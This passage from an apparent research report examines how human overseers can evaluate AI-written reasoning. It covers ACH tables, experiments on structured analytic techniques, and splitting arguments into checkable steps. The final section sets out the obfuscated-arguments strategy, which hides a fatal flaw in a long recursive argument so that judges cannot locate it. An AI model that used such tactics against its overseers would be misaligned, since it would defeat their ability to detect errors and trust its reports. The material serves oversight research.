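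Vague hypotheses benefit most from counting only inconsistencies. If the overseer added a fourth column for "some unknown software fault", hardly anything could be inconsistent with it, so it would score 0 and rank first. A Bayesian calculation penalizes a vague hypothesis because it is compatible with so many outcomes that it makes none of them very probable. An overseer who only counts inconsistencies therefore favors an AI system's vague explanation over a specific one that turned out to be slightly wrong.

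### What the procedure leaves open

Heuer never defines "consistent". It could mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, or just that the two seem to go together. The overseer who found the error message could reasonably have said that 40% is common enough to be consistent with a network failure. The message would then fit both hypotheses, the overseer would drop it, and the result would be a tie. The same fact leads to different results depending on what the overseer counts as consistent, and neither result is the 86% that Bayes' theorem gives.

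Heuer suggests fixing this by writing in each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The British defence ministry's handbook partly does this. As Dhami and colleagues describe it, analysts score each cell from 0, for a probability below 10%, to 4, for one above 75%, and add up the scores. Supporting evidence therefore counts, which departs considerably from Heuer's rule, although analysts who follow the handbook would still believe they were using ACH.

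Analysts also have to decide what counts as one item of evidence. The table lists the shop's recovery as a single row, but an overseer could just as well list the recovery of the product pages and the recovery of the checkout separately. The AI system's own change would then score 2, level with the other hypotheses, although nobody has learned anything new. A third row for customer accounts would move it to last place. The philosopher Nicholaos Jones considers this a structural flaw in ACH, because the procedure has no principled way to divide up the evidence.

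Splitting the evidence into more rows does not change the result of a correct Bayesian calculation. Once the product pages have recovered, the checkout will almost certainly recover too, whichever hypothesis is true, so the second row adds almost nothing. This works only because the calculation accounts for how the items depend on each other, which a simple count does not.

Items that look separate can depend on each other in less obvious ways. Two rows count against the network as the cause: the provider recorded no fault, and other shops stayed online. Suppose each would be three times as probable if the network had been working. If they are independent, together they favour a working network by 9 to 1. But if the overseer took both from the provider's status page, one error on that page could explain both, and together they might favour it by little more than 3 to 1. Counting them once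 would reduce the network's score to 1, the same as the score for the AI system's change. The ten AI-written papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagine, which all rest on one doubtful assumption, would look like ten separate rows in such a table.

ACH0's designers warn that dependent items can make the scores misleading. Dhami and colleagues add that working through the rows one at a time discourages analysts from noticing how items are related. In *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (2005), Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues propose converting the table into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts affect the probability of which others. A direct conversion has arrows only between hypotheses and evidence, but the analyst can then add what the table couldn't show, such as a common source behind two reports. They consider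 this particularly important for rumours and deception. The conversion also makes the analyst state base rates. But the analyst has to supply many probabilities that nobody has measured, which is work that Heuer and the ACH0 team wanted to spare people.

*Analytic Abduction* (2026) notes that ACH also leaves to unaided judgment how hypotheses interact and how far ahead one must be before anyone acts on it. For example, a brief network fault might be harmless under the old database setting but fatal under the new one, so that the hypotheses in two columns of the table are each partly right. A score of 1 against 2 may be enough reason to look more closely at the AI system's changes, but hardly enough to shut the system down.

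### Comparing conclusions and questioning an inference

An overseer who asks critical questions checks whether an argument's premises support its conclusion. With analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the overseer compares several conclusions to see which best fits all the evidence.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software for people and language models that records relations within an argument and between evidence and different claims. Within an argument, it follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, in which a warrant is the often unstated rule that makes evidence relevant to a claim. In one example, a city considers protected bike lanes because streets with them have fewer injuries. The warrant is that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes, and someone can accept the injury figures but dispute this rule. To compare claims, the software also records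 whether an item of evidence counts for or against each one, much as an analyst does in a row of an ACH table.

Each cell in such a table stands for an inference that the analyst doesn't write out. For instance, the "I" for the provider's records depends on the argument that the provider would have recorded a fault if there had been one. The analyst can test that argument by asking whether the provider was in a position to know and whether it is honest about its own failures. If the answer to either critical question is no, the cell should change. Murukannaiah and colleagues combined the two methods in 2015 as Arg-ACH. Dhami and colleagues explain that Arg-ACH uses argumentation schemes to draw out users' premises and the critical questions that apply to them.

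ACH helps most with what critical questions leave unsettled. For example, the questions about the engineer Ines Moreau's testimony didn't settle how strong the warehouse roof was. An overseer who compares hypotheses has to say what might be true instead. For GPT-5.6 Sol's training method, the list would include "the method works" and "the score is the best of several lucky runs". Higher scores fit both, so the overseer would drop the evidence the write-up relied on. The overseer would then have to look for evidence that distinguishes the two, such as results from new runs, with equal numbers for the old and new methods.

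The two methods also differ in how much work they take. The small table about the outage takes 21 ratings to assess one conclusion, and a forty-page report may contain dozens of inferences. An overseer with one afternoon could draw up a table for the main conclusion but would need a quicker way to check the steps that lead to it.

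## What experiments found about structured analytic techniques

More than a decade after structured techniques became compulsory for US intelligence analysts, Artner and colleagues concluded that the agencies had made little effort to find out whether the techniques improved the analysts' work. Most existing experiments concern the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Nobody in the experiments below judged AI-written arguments, so the experiments' relevance to people overseeing AI is indirect. But in some of them the researchers knew the right answer, which is rare in research on critical questions.

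### Fifty analysts and a case with a known answer

Dhami and colleagues published the most detailed test of ACH, a randomised trial, in 2019. Fifty British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience took part. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day ACH course from their organisation's own trainers and then had to use the method. The other half took the course only after the experiment.

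All the analysts worked on the same invented case, in which a government is holding a man from a region with four tribes: the Acanda (5% of the population), the Bango (20%), the Conda (30%) and the Dengo (45%). The analysts learned 12 facts about him, such as which languages he speaks and whether he practises a religion, and what percentage of each tribe has each characteristic. They had to judge which tribe he most probably belongs to.

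The analysts had exact figures for everything, so Bayes' theorem gives a correct answer. If the 12 facts are independent of each other within each tribe, the probability that the man is a Conda is 46%, a Dengo 31%, a Bango 15% and an Acanda 8%. Analysts need both the facts and the population shares to calculate these probabilities. Going by the shares alone, he is most likely a Dengo. The 12 facts fit the Acanda and the Conda about equally well, but there are six times as many Conda.

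| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 facts as evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how much the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

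(The smaller totals leave out analysts whose notes didn't contain the necessary information.)

ACH users were more thorough in several ways, but they were right about as often as the other analysts, and neither group did much better than the one in four expected from guessing. Because there were so few analysts, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about plus or minus 27 percentage points. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

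ACH has no step for considering base rates, which here were the population shares. About half of the untrained analysts used them, but only three of the ACH users did. A procedure can apparently distract people from information they would otherwise have used. The critical questions about expert opinion carry a similar risk, because they also leave out base rates.

The unequal shares in this case were realistic, even if they were bound to make ACH look bad. Hypotheses are seldom equally likely at the start, and an overseer who investigates an outage or a surprising result usually has some idea of the common causes.

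The untrained analysts also weren't relying on intuition alone. Their instructions were to consider every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic facts and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Fourteen of them drew a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and only four relied only on supporting evidence. The trial therefore compared an eight-step procedure with a short set of instructions, and the analysts given the short instructions did about as well.

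### Analysts who skip steps

Most of the ACH users departed from the method. Only five followed Heuer's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 added up the evidence for and against. Eleven reordered their tables by how diagnostic each fact was, as instructed, and nine others deleted some facts instead. Ten never checked how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions, and seven named no future events that would change it.

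Some of these departures were sensible, since an analyst who counts supporting evidence is closer to Bayes' theorem than one who follows the rule. But because of them, the trial tested ACH as people use it after half a day of training, not the method Heuer described. Dhami and colleagues mention an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

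In a survey of 80 analysts at a US agency, reported in the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, one in three said they never used structured techniques. Analysts who'd had training or who thought the techniques valuable used them more, while time pressure made no significant difference. An organisation can't assume that its overseers will follow the procedure it gives them, even if they have enough time.

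### Knowing which evidence matters

The 50 analysts also stated how probable each tribe was and rated how useful each fact had been. A separate analysis of these answers found the clearest benefit of ACH in any of the experiments. The researchers calculated how much each fact helps to identify the man's tribe and compared this with the analysts' ratings. The correlation was 0.68 for ACH users and 0.17 for the others, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Comparing every fact with every hypothesis seems to have taught people which facts distinguish the tribes.

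Surprisingly, ACH users gained little from this knowledge. Untrained analysts who rated the facts better also gave more accurate probabilities, but there was almost no such relationship among ACH users. The researchers tentatively suggest that ACH makes people concentrate on one row of the table at a time and then gives them only a crude way to combine the rows.

The crude scoring can also produce opposite conclusions from the same opinions. Suppose two analysts agree that five facts count mildly against hypothesis A and that three facts count more strongly against hypothesis B, and disagree only about what the label "very inconsistent" means. Both count five points against A. The first analyst marks each of the three facts as "very inconsistent" with B, counts six points against B, and prefers A. The second reserves that label for near-impossibilities, counts three points against B, and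 prefers B.

Both groups gave poor probability estimates. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they added up to 177% on average for ACH users and 154% for the others. The table compares the errors in these estimates with those that some very simple strategies would have produced.

| Source of the estimates | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
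| Analysts without a set technique | 21 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| The population shares, ignoring all 12 facts | 9.5 |

The differences between the two groups of analysts could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that ACH does harm. The size of the errors is more worrying, because analysts who had studied 12 accurate facts gave worse estimates than they would have by repeating the population shares.

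Much of the error came from figures that added up to more than 100%, which is easy to fix afterwards. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four figures to total 100%, the average error across both groups fell from 23 points to 15. When they also averaged the figures from all 50 analysts, it fell to 9, about the same as for the population shares. Averaging reduced the error in random numbers by a similar amount, so most of this gain was arithmetic. But averaging also made the analysts' figures more likely to put the tribes in the right order. It didn't do this for random numbers, so the analysts did know something, although it was hard to detect in any one person's figures.

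### Evidence without exact figures

Defenders of ACH object that real intelligence doesn't arrive as a list of accurate percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder in almost every way, and that they see no reason ACH should help with those if it doesn't help with an easy one. Their reply isn't conclusive, because one purpose of the table is to spare people from keeping many facts and hypotheses in mind, which matters less when all 12 facts fit on a page.

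*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used a more realistic task. In an online study, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether a gang member or a street artist was responsible for the graffiti in each of six cases. They had a background check, which called one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants. Each informant had a reliability rating from a system that NATO uses, with ratings from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged". About half of the participants used ACH, with a tool modelled on existing ACH software.

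Such cases have no known answer, so Karvetski and Mandel measured whether people's judgments were consistent. Before seeing the cases, participants stated what probability they attached to expressions such as "likely". The researchers used these figures to calculate what each person ought to conclude. In one case, the background check and an informant of unknown reliability pointed to a street artist, while a completely reliable informant said the suspect belonged to a gang. Participants' own figures implied a 71% chance, on average, that the suspect was a gang member. Instead, they put the chance of a gang member at 67% and the chance of a street artist at 51%, although the suspect had to be exactly one of the two. Scaled to total 100%, their figure for a gang member was 58%.

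ACH users had no advantage on any test. They were as likely as the others to give probabilities that added up to more than 100% and to draw conclusions that were too weak for their evidence. Across both groups, people's final choice matched the hypothesis they had called more probable only about three-quarters of the time. Some cases came in mirror-image pairs, with the two hypotheses swapped. ACH users' answers within a pair differed by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 for the others, so if anything the procedure made people less consistent.

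In their tables, ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If someone considers an informant's claim no more reliable than a coin toss, it should count equally for both hypotheses. But ACH users treated such evidence as favouring the hypothesis it mentioned, about a third as strongly as evidence they regarded as certain. This shows that ACH failed to prevent the mistake, but not that ACH caused it, because participants without ACH didn't fill in tables.

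This experiment partly answers ACH's defenders. ACH didn't help even when the evidence was vague and unreliable. The software led people through the scoring, so skipped steps are less likely to explain the lack of benefit than in the trial with 50 analysts. But the participants weren't analysts, and their only training was one slide and some instructions along the way. They were given three items of evidence and two hypotheses, so the experiment didn't test whether ACH helps people handle a lot of evidence or think of explanations they would have missed.

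### Repeated evidence and the order in which it arrives

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, 2020) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into smaller steps. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them deal with related evidence. ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if each were independent evidence. They did this even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

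An overseer who put Bowkis and colleagues' ten overlapping papers into such a table might therefore count their shared assumption ten times, even after a warning. Merging the ten rows before scoring them might work better, but the overseer would first have to notice the shared assumption.

Participants in this experiment also judged the hypotheses before and after using ACH. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, their probabilities became less coherent. Averages of several people's answers were less accurate after ACH than before it, and the gap widened as the groups grew. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that people share, so ACH may have led people to make the same mistakes. Having several overseers judge the same report would help less if they all used the same flawed procedure.

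ACH is mainly meant to reduce confirmation bias, but the experiments on this are also discouraging. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor order effects, in which people draw different conclusions from the same evidence depending on what they see first. Maegherman and colleagues had 191 law students decide what further evidence to collect about a suspect. Some had learned ACH, and the others had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and they gave similar estimates of guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the table.

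*Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter that pools earlier studies, argues that there is no compelling evidence that order effects or confirmation bias work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. This gives some reason to apply these results beyond intelligence work. But how strongly order matters probably depends on the amount and type of information, accountability, and whether people must rely on memory. An overseer can reread earlier parts of a report, and so might be less vulnerable to order effects than someone who hears the evidence once.

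### Experiments that favour structure

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, obtained a more favourable result with a task closer to real analysis. They gave 24 employees of a research company 60 items of evidence about an explosion that occurred on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The navy had considered three causes: a crewman had rammed the bags of gunpowder in too hard, friction had created a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. The first 30 items mostly favoured the ramming and the device. Later evidence against both left friction with the best balance of support, at least in the researchers' own view. (The real cause is still uncertain.)

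People could tell when new evidence contradicted their current beliefs, but they gave it less weight than evidence that supported them. ACH reduced this bias among participants who had never worked as analysts. It didn't help those with analytic experience, partly because they were less biased to begin with. Dhami and colleagues note in their account of the published version that ACH also didn't make people more willing to abandon their first hypothesis.

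This is the most encouraging finding about ACH for overseers, because many of them will have no training in weighing evidence. But it is tentative, because each condition had only 12 people and the comparison by experience splits them into even smaller groups. ACH users also rated each item as they read it, while the others rated all 60 at the end, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable. And since nobody knows what caused the explosion, the experiment couldn't show whether less bias led to more correct answers. In an earlier experiment by Folker (1999), which used problems with known answers, ACH helped analysts with one problem but not with another.

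The dissertation on structured techniques is the most favourable to them overall. Its review, based on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, found moderate to strong evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), brainstorming and devil's advocacy. It also found that conflict tends to improve analysis, that people are less creative when they collaborate face to face, and that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported the findings on face-to-face collaboration and weighing evidence.

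The finding about conflict agrees with the debate experiments, in which an opponent helped judges more than free questioning did. The finding about weighing evidence casts some doubt on ACH's scoring rule, which depends on contrary evidence. This finding and the 50 analysts' usefulness ratings both suggest that ACH might help by making people consider how much each item matters. The finding also suggests that Heuer's way of adding up the results contributes little. The review came before the larger ACH experiments described above, and the earlier experiments had few participants and rarely measured accuracy.

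In a 2020 experiment by the TRACE project ("trackable reasoning and analysis for crowdsourcing and evaluation"), graders rated the reasoning of people who used the project's flexible software higher than that of people who followed a technique with a fixed order of steps or people who reasoned without help. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) describe the project in *User-Centered Design and Experimentation to Develop Effective Software for Evidence-Based Reasoning*.

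This suggests that people reason better when they can choose what to do next. An overseer who spots a suspicious figure could pursue it at once, whereas a fixed sequence might require them to list hypotheses first. But the fixed technique wasn't ACH as Heuer designed it, since it had no table and counted supporting evidence. The graders also assessed the quality of the reasoning, not whether people reached the right answer.

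Murukannaiah and colleagues trained 20 students to use either ordinary ACH or Arg-ACH, which combines ACH with critical questions. The Arg-ACH users searched more completely, stated more of their assumptions and reasoned in a way that was easier to repeat. This is some evidence that critical questions can improve a comparison of hypotheses, but Dhami and colleagues point out that it's unclear how adding them would reduce bias or make people more accurate.

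### Teamwork, records and the quality of analysis

Heuer doubted that accuracy is the right measure of a technique and preferred to judge it by the quality of the analysis. In a 2009 lecture to the US National Academies, he argued that what counts as accurate depends on what people know at the time, and that it's hard to tell whether a probability estimate was accurate. He is right about single forecasts, because an analyst who gives an event a 70% chance isn't necessarily mistaken if it doesn't happen. But researchers can measure accuracy over many judgments, or with a case that has a calculable answer.

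Heuer also believed that ACH helps teams, because a shared table shows colleagues where they disagree and makes the disagreement less personal. Convertino and colleagues studied nine groups of three students who used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in all the groups and was stronger when members started with similar beliefs. No group worked without ACH, so the study can't show whether the table reduced the bias. But it suggests that an organisation should choose overseers who disagree from the start, whatever procedure they use.

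The written record that structured techniques leave, which defenders also value, may not show how analysts reached their conclusions. In the trial with 50 analysts, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table, so a manager who read the table would have been misled about their reasoning. Artner and colleagues found a related problem in a small sample of real intelligence reports. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest, but some of them left the key assumptions and the logic behind the technique unclear. The techniques may not be the reason for the broader coverage, since analysts who choose to use them may be more thorough anyway.

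A 2024 review of ACH, covering seven articles on six experiments, concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may even harm it, though parts of it might be useful. The review advised agencies not to make ACH compulsory. One of its two authors had helped run several of these experiments, including those with the 50 analysts and the 227 graduates. Much of the negative evidence therefore comes from overlapping teams, but separate studies by Whitesmith and by Maegherman and colleagues had similar results.

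Researchers have also begun to test parts of ACH. In one experiment, 161 students and university staff read the same evidence in one of three layouts: Heuer's layout, plain text, or a table with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns. People who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely than the others to choose the hypothesis favoured by supporting evidence alone. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read everything about one hypothesis before moving on to the next. The layout did not affect whether people took the credibility of the evidence into account.

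The same researchers tested whether analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to correct. They gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets pairs of hypotheses with evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent. About two-thirds weighed both kinds of evidence, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH recommends. Nearly all of those who weighed both kinds changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence alone did. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result does not support Heuer's rule.

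### Training that improved probability judgments

Agencies could also teach analysts how to combine probabilities. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) uses a well-known medical problem to show how hard combining them is. Of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. When a researcher asked 100 physicians how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer, 95 gave answers roughly ten times too high.

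The problem becomes easier when people count cases instead of combining percentages. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the roughly 103 women who test positive have cancer, or slightly less than 8%.

Mandel taught 43 trainee analysts at a Canadian military school to draw this reasoning as a tree, which splits a group of cases into smaller and smaller groups. They solved eight problems before the short tutorial and eight similar ones straight after it. In each problem, they gave the probability that a person belonged to each of two groups, then chose one group. The proportion of trainees whose two probabilities always added up to 100% rose from 54% to 83%, and the proportion who always chose the group they had called more probable rose from 53% to 83%. Their probabilities also moved closer to the Bayes' theorem answers,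 mainly on the problems where they had made the largest errors.

All the trainees took the tutorial, so practice on the first eight problems may explain part of the improvement. The two groups were also equally common in every problem, so the test didn't show whether trainees had learned to use unequal base rates, which caused so much trouble in the tribe case. But earlier experiments by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer suggest that the effects of such training can last. People who learned to count cases in a single session of one to two hours did as well five weeks to three months later as they did right after the training, while people who learned Bayes' theorem as a formula forgot much of it.

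Other kinds of training have also reduced bias. Morewedge and colleagues found that a single session of a video game about confirmation bias, with practice and personal feedback, reduced bias for at least two months. In an older experiment, Lord and colleagues asked people to imagine how they would have responded if the same evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. This made people less inclined to dismiss evidence they disliked. An overseer could do this in a minute by asking, "Would I accept this method if it had produced the opposite result?"

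*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways to make forecasts of world events more accurate, including better forecasters, psychological interventions, statistical algorithms and finer probability scales. Organisations can use some of these without asking individual analysts to follow a longer procedure.

Overseers would usually have to estimate the percentages given in Mandel's problems, but even rough estimates can show how much weight an objection should get. Suppose an overseer estimates that one in 20 of a system's reports has a serious flaw, and that a list of critical questions produces a strong objection to 90% of flawed reports and 30% of sound ones. Of 200 reports, 10 would be flawed, and 9 of those would draw an objection. So would 57 of the 190 sound reports. Only 9 of the 66 reports with an objection,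 or about 14%, would be flawed, so an overseer who rejected all 66 would reject about six sound reports for every flawed one.

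## Splitting long AI reasoning into parts that people can check

Critical questions and the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) both take more time than an overseer usually has for a forty-page report. Decomposed evaluation divides the work. Someone splits a long argument into small steps, different people judge the steps separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers into a verdict. Each judge sees only a small piece, so none of them has to understand the whole argument, and the length and polish of the full report are less likely to sway them.

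### From a report to a tree of claims

Suppose a bakery chain asks an AI system why sales have fallen in one town, and the system concludes that a new supermarket took the customers. An overseer can arrange the argument as a tree, with the conclusion at the top, its supporting claims below, and the evidence for those claims at the bottom. The overseer then gives each judge one step to check.

| Judge | Claim to assess | Support the judge sees |
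|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales began to fall in the month the supermarket opened | Monthly till records |
| 2 | The shops nearest the supermarket lost the most | Till records for each shop |
| 3 | The chain's own products and prices didn't change | Two years of price lists |
| 4 | The supermarket caused the fall in sales | The three claims above, taken as true |

Each judge estimates how likely the claim is, given its support. Judge 4 never looks at the till records, and judge 1 doesn't need to know what the report concludes. The simplest way to combine the estimates is a weakest-link rule, which accepts the conclusion if every step's estimate is high enough.

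That rule overrates long arguments. If an argument has fifty steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being sound, no single step looks weak, but the chance that all of them are sound is only 36%. The conclusion may still be true for other reasons. Multiplying the ratings would account for the number of steps, but the result would depend heavily on whether a judge wrote 98% or 95%, and few people can estimate probabilities that precisely.

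Critical questions apply to the individual steps. Judge 4 assesses an inference from a correlation to a cause, and so should ask whether a third factor could explain the pattern. Judge 3 might ask whether a price list would show that the chain had switched to cheaper flour.

ACH applies at the top of the tree, where the overseer chooses between final answers. An overseer who lists rival explanations might think of roadworks outside the same shops, and would then notice that the first two claims fit the roadworks as well as they fit the supermarket. Judges 1 to 3 can't discover this by checking their own claims, however carefully, because those claims are true.

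### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In 2020 the research organisation Ought tested whether people who each saw only one step of an argument could jointly tell true claims from false ones. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film had progressive views on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then supported the claim with a tree of subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

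The judges didn't see the review. At least four of them rated each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. For comparison, Ought collected ratings of the claim on its own, and of the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
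| One step of the full tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the results. It chose them separately for each row, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. For the full trees, this meant rejecting a claim if almost any judge rated any step below 23%. Under three other settings that Ought reports for the full trees, 55% to 67% of verdicts were correct.

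Seeing evidence seems to have helped judges more than having the argument split into parts. Most of the improvement came when judges saw quotations, and the further gain from subclaims is too small to distinguish from chance. The full trees had only about four steps each, yet assessing one claim about a single-page review took about 32 ratings per tree.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Average ratings were mostly above 50%, even for claims that the experts had written to be false. Nine false claims passed a middling cut-off, and in eight of them, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no support. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading.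 But the reviewer was glad because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation could show that something was missing.

A question such as "does the support cover every part of the claim?" might have exposed that gap, but it wouldn't have helped where the missing information was outside the step. For example, another false claim was that a film's characters were high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". Remarks scattered through the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The second expert couldn't fit those remarks into a short quotation, so the judge of that step had no way to find them.

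Splitting also hurt some true claims. At the same cut-off, 12 of them failed, half because the evidence was indirect. For example, a reviewer can praise a film for two paragraphs without any single sentence proving that they liked it. AI research reports also often rest on indirect evidence, with many modest results that support the same conclusion.

Ought also reports that its own employees wrote the claims and the trees, knew the purpose of the experiment, and picked claims that suited small trees. The results come from a first attempt at the method and don't show how well it works on arguments with fifty steps.

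### People checking an AI model's steps

Later experiments have had people check reasoning produced by AI models. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people review four- to seven-step solutions to school mathematics problems. Most of the solutions came from a collection with deliberately planted errors. Each participant reviewed ten solutions, decided whether each was correct and, if not, picked out the faulty step.

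People who read the solutions as plain text detected 73.5% of the errors, while those who used one of three interactive displays detected between 80.6% and 85.6%. The best display was a diagram that connected each intermediate result to the numbers it came from. People who used it were also slightly faster, taking 58 seconds per solution compared with 65 for plain text.

This result is encouraging, because the solutions had known answers and the layout alone made a difference. Unlike Ought's judges, participants could always see the original problem, so they kept the context when the reasoning was split into steps. But a detection rate doesn't count false alarms. Of the 500 solutions in the pool, 450 contained an error, so the experiment mainly tested whether people could spot mistakes and rarely tested whether they would accept correct reasoning. Anyone can also recheck a sum from what is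 on the screen, but they can't check a claim about sales or training methods that way.

Real reasoning by AI models is long and messy. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find errors in a reasoning trace, the text a model produces as it works toward an answer. Several complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four said they couldn't connect conclusions to their premises because the reasoning branched, jumped and corrected itself. Before anyone can judge such a trace step by step, someone has to identify the steps and how they depend on each other.

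Chen and colleagues built software that splits reasoning traces of dozens to over a hundred steps into parts that people can check. A language model identifies the premises of each step, a fact-checking tool searches the web, and a logic program tests whether the step follows from its premises. In their example, a model calculates how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025 by subtracting 1992 from 2025. The subtraction follows from the premise that the telescope was launched in 1992, but it was launched in 1990. A judge who saw only the subtraction and was told to take the launch year as true would be right to accept it.

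A human judge using the software will see some steps with a premise missing, because language models found about 90% of the premises in earlier research. To miss fewer errors, the software also flags a claim whenever web sources conflict or it finds none, so users have to sort out the false alarms. The 16 people whom Chen and colleagues interviewed found it easier to locate errors with the software than in plain text, but we can't tell from interviews how often their verdicts were right.

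### The cost of fifty steps

An AI report might easily contain fifty inferences. If an overseer asks six critical questions about each and spends 30 seconds per question, the 300 questions take two and a half hours, plus the time needed to split up the report and identify the schemes. With seven or eight judges per step, as in Ought's experiment, the questions take about 19 hours in total. Thirty seconds is only long enough to answer from the report itself. If one question in ten needed a ten-minute search, the searches would add another five hours per judge.

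Mistaken objections are a more serious problem than the time checking takes. If a checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, a sound argument with fifty steps has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of passing without a flag.

| Steps in a sound argument | No flag, if the checker wrongly flags 5% of steps | No flag, if the checker wrongly flags 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
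| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% |

Even a 5% error rate is hard to achieve when each step has six questions, because the checker has to keep mistaken objections below one question in a hundred.

Now suppose that half of all fifty-step reports contain one flawed step, and that the checker catches a flawed step 80% of the time. The checker will flag something in 98% of the flawed reports, but also in 92% of the sound ones. An overseer who rejected every flagged report and accepted the rest would judge only 53% of reports correctly, even though the checker is good at judging individual steps.

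A second opinion on the flagged steps would help considerably. Suppose another person with the same error rates checks only those steps, about three per report, and a report fails only if both people object to the same step. Then 88% of sound reports pass and 68% of flawed reports fail, so 78% of verdicts are correct. But nearly a third of flawed reports pass, compared with 2% before, which may be unacceptable if a single mistake could do great harm.

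These calculations assume that errors are independent. If a checker's mistaken flags cluster in a few reports they dislike, more than 8% of sound reports will pass without a flag. A second person who shares the first one's misconceptions will correct fewer mistakes.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

The calculations also assume that a careful person who looks at the faulty step has a good chance of recognising it, and that there are few enough steps to check them all. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe arguments that don't meet these assumptions. They ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated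 arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found those primes, but a quick mathematical test shows that they exist. A dishonest debater who denies this picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those two claims is false, but an honest opponent who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. If the opponent challenges one claim anyway, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same claim about each half. Almost every claim about a small range is true, so a judge who checks a few of them will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

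The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side considers reliable and the other suspects is flawed, and every step that anyone checks holds up.

The method works outside mathematics too. The debater picks a relevant-sounding subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend each of these two claims in the same way. After six rounds there are 64 claims. If only one is false, an overseer who examines ten at random has a 16% chance of coming across it.

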